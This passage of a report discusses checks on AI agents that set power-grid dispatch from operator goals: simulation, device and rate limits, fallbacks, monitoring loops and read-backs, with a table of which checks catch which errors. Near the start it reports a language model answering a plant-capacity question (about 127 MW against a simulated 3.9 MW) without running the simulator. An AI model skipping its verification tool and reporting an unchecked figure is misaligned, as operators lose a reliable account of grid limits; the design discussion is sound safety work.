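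A simulator also can't help if the agent bypasses it. While developing Grid-Mind, Shamseldein asked the language model DeepSeek-R1 for the maximum demand that one node could take. It answered about 127 MW without running the simulation. The simulated limit was 3.9 MW. Grid-Mind now sends such questions straight to the simulator. In later tests the models ran the simulation even without this rule, so the rule's benefit is hard to measure. Rafy's design is stricter because the agent itself has no credentials to operate the equipment.

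### Limits at the device

A limit in the plant's own controller works even when the simulator is wrong. If engineers set plant A's controller to reject any setpoint above 60 MW, it would block A = 100 whether the cause was a typing error, a bad simulation or a misread goal. The check adds no noticeable delay. But a fixed limit doesn't adapt to changes in the grid. If one line is out for repair, even 60 MW may be too much, because losing the other line would cut plant A off.

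A rate limit restricts how fast a setpoint can change. If plant A's output can rise by only 2 MW a minute, a mistaken order to go from 60 to 100 MW takes 20 minutes to carry out, and an operator has several dispatch runs to notice it. The same limit on plant B would be a problem if plant A failed, because B would need 30 minutes to go from 40 to 100 MW and the city would be short of power until then. Engineers can partly avoid this by letting plant B's output change faster when frequency is low.

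The *Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), a guide for utilities from Idaho National Laboratory, recommends considering a fallback for when an AI system's outputs leave their expected range. For example, the equipment could switch to conservative fixed rules instead of shutting down. The workbook also suggests a manual override that works without a restart. It leaves each utility to decide what a safe state is and has no data on how often such range limits catch errors. For the two-plant city, A = 60 and B = 40 would be a sensible fallback, but the operator in the emissions example didn't want that dispatch.

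### Monitoring and reversal

Monitoring is half of the work in intent-based networking. Clemm and colleagues describe two loops. In the inner loop, software compares the network's behaviour with the stored goal and corrects any drift without involving a person. In the outer loop, the operator reads reports on the results and can change the goal.

The inner loop is good at catching equipment that fails, settings that somebody changes later, and actions that don't have the expected effect. It doesn't catch a wrong translation that the operator has approved, because the stored goal is also wrong. If the system has recorded "cut emissions" as "at most 70 tonnes an hour", it will find that A = 60 complies and will bring plant A back to 60 MW whenever it drifts above that. An operator who wanted 40 tonnes can discover the mistake only in the outer loop, by reading the report, and every hour until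 then adds 30 tonnes of emissions.

In *AI-driven Intent-Based Networking Approach for Self-configuration of Next Generation Networks*, Hossain and Aljoby (2026) criticise this kind of monitoring for often reacting only after something has gone wrong. They propose predicting which goals the network is about to miss. That would save time when equipment is failing, but a prediction based on a misread goal would also fail to catch the misreading.

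RFC 9315 also calls for a way to return to an earlier safe state. This is easier on a data network than on a power grid, where the old setpoints may no longer suit current conditions. If demand has risen from 100 to 110 MW since the command, restoring the previous dispatch leaves the city 10 MW short. To undo an action, a grid operator usually has to rerun the optimiser with the corrected goal and get a new dispatch.

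### Which checks cover the purpose?

Three errors in the two-plant city show how much the checks differ. In the first, one line is out for repair and an agent still orders A = 100, which immediately overloads the other line. In the second, both lines are working, so A = 100 breaks only the N-1 rule. In the third, the agent orders A = 60 when the operator wanted A = 0.

| Check | Overload now | N-1 broken | Wrong purpose |
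|---|---|---|---|
| Question about blank fields | No | No | No |
| Read-back with numbers and consequences | If the operator notices | If the operator notices | If the operator notices |
| Choice between two results | If one of them is safe | If one of them is safe | If one of them is A = 0 |
| Restricted commands | No | No | No |
| Simulation of present limits | Yes | No | No |
| Simulation with N-1 | Yes | Yes | No |
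| 60 MW limit at plant A | Yes | Yes | No |
| Monitoring against the stored goal | Yes, after release | Only if the goal includes N-1 | No |

Only the two checks that show results to a person can catch the third error. Offering a choice is probably the better of the two, because an operator who sees only A = 60 and B = 40 has to think of the cleaner dispatch unprompted, and the one on the screen looks reasonable.

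The survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) recommends that language models resolve ambiguity while separate programs decide whether the resulting configuration is correct. This approach is good for checking feasibility, but the programs can test only what somebody has specified, so a wrong guess about the purpose can pass every check. *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* (2026) is more cautious, recommending that when sources conflict or information is incomplete, a system should leave the ambiguity unresolved and ask for more information before settling on a value.

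Some purposes can be written as ordinary limits. If the operator wanted A = 0 because a storm could bring down both lines, adding that double failure to the contingency list would make the simulation reject A = 60. If the aim was lower emissions, a cap of 40 tonnes an hour would also rule out A = 60. These limits are the most dependable way to check that an action serves its purpose, because they don't rely on anyone's attention during the shift. But someone who knows the purpose has to write the limit first, and the operator's sentence didn't contain a number.

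There is little evidence that people catch a wrong purpose. Shamseldein's results cover missing fields, with five cases of each kind. In the test of Clarify, the user answered five or six questions for each of three simulated routers, and GPT-4 wrote every rule correctly, so there were no errors to catch in the read-back. Mondal and colleagues say the tool needs much more testing with real operators. There seems to be no published study of how often control-room staff notice that a workable dispatch is the wrong one. Researchers could measure this by giving operators a purpose, showing them read-backs, only some of which match it, and recording which ones they approve and how long they take.
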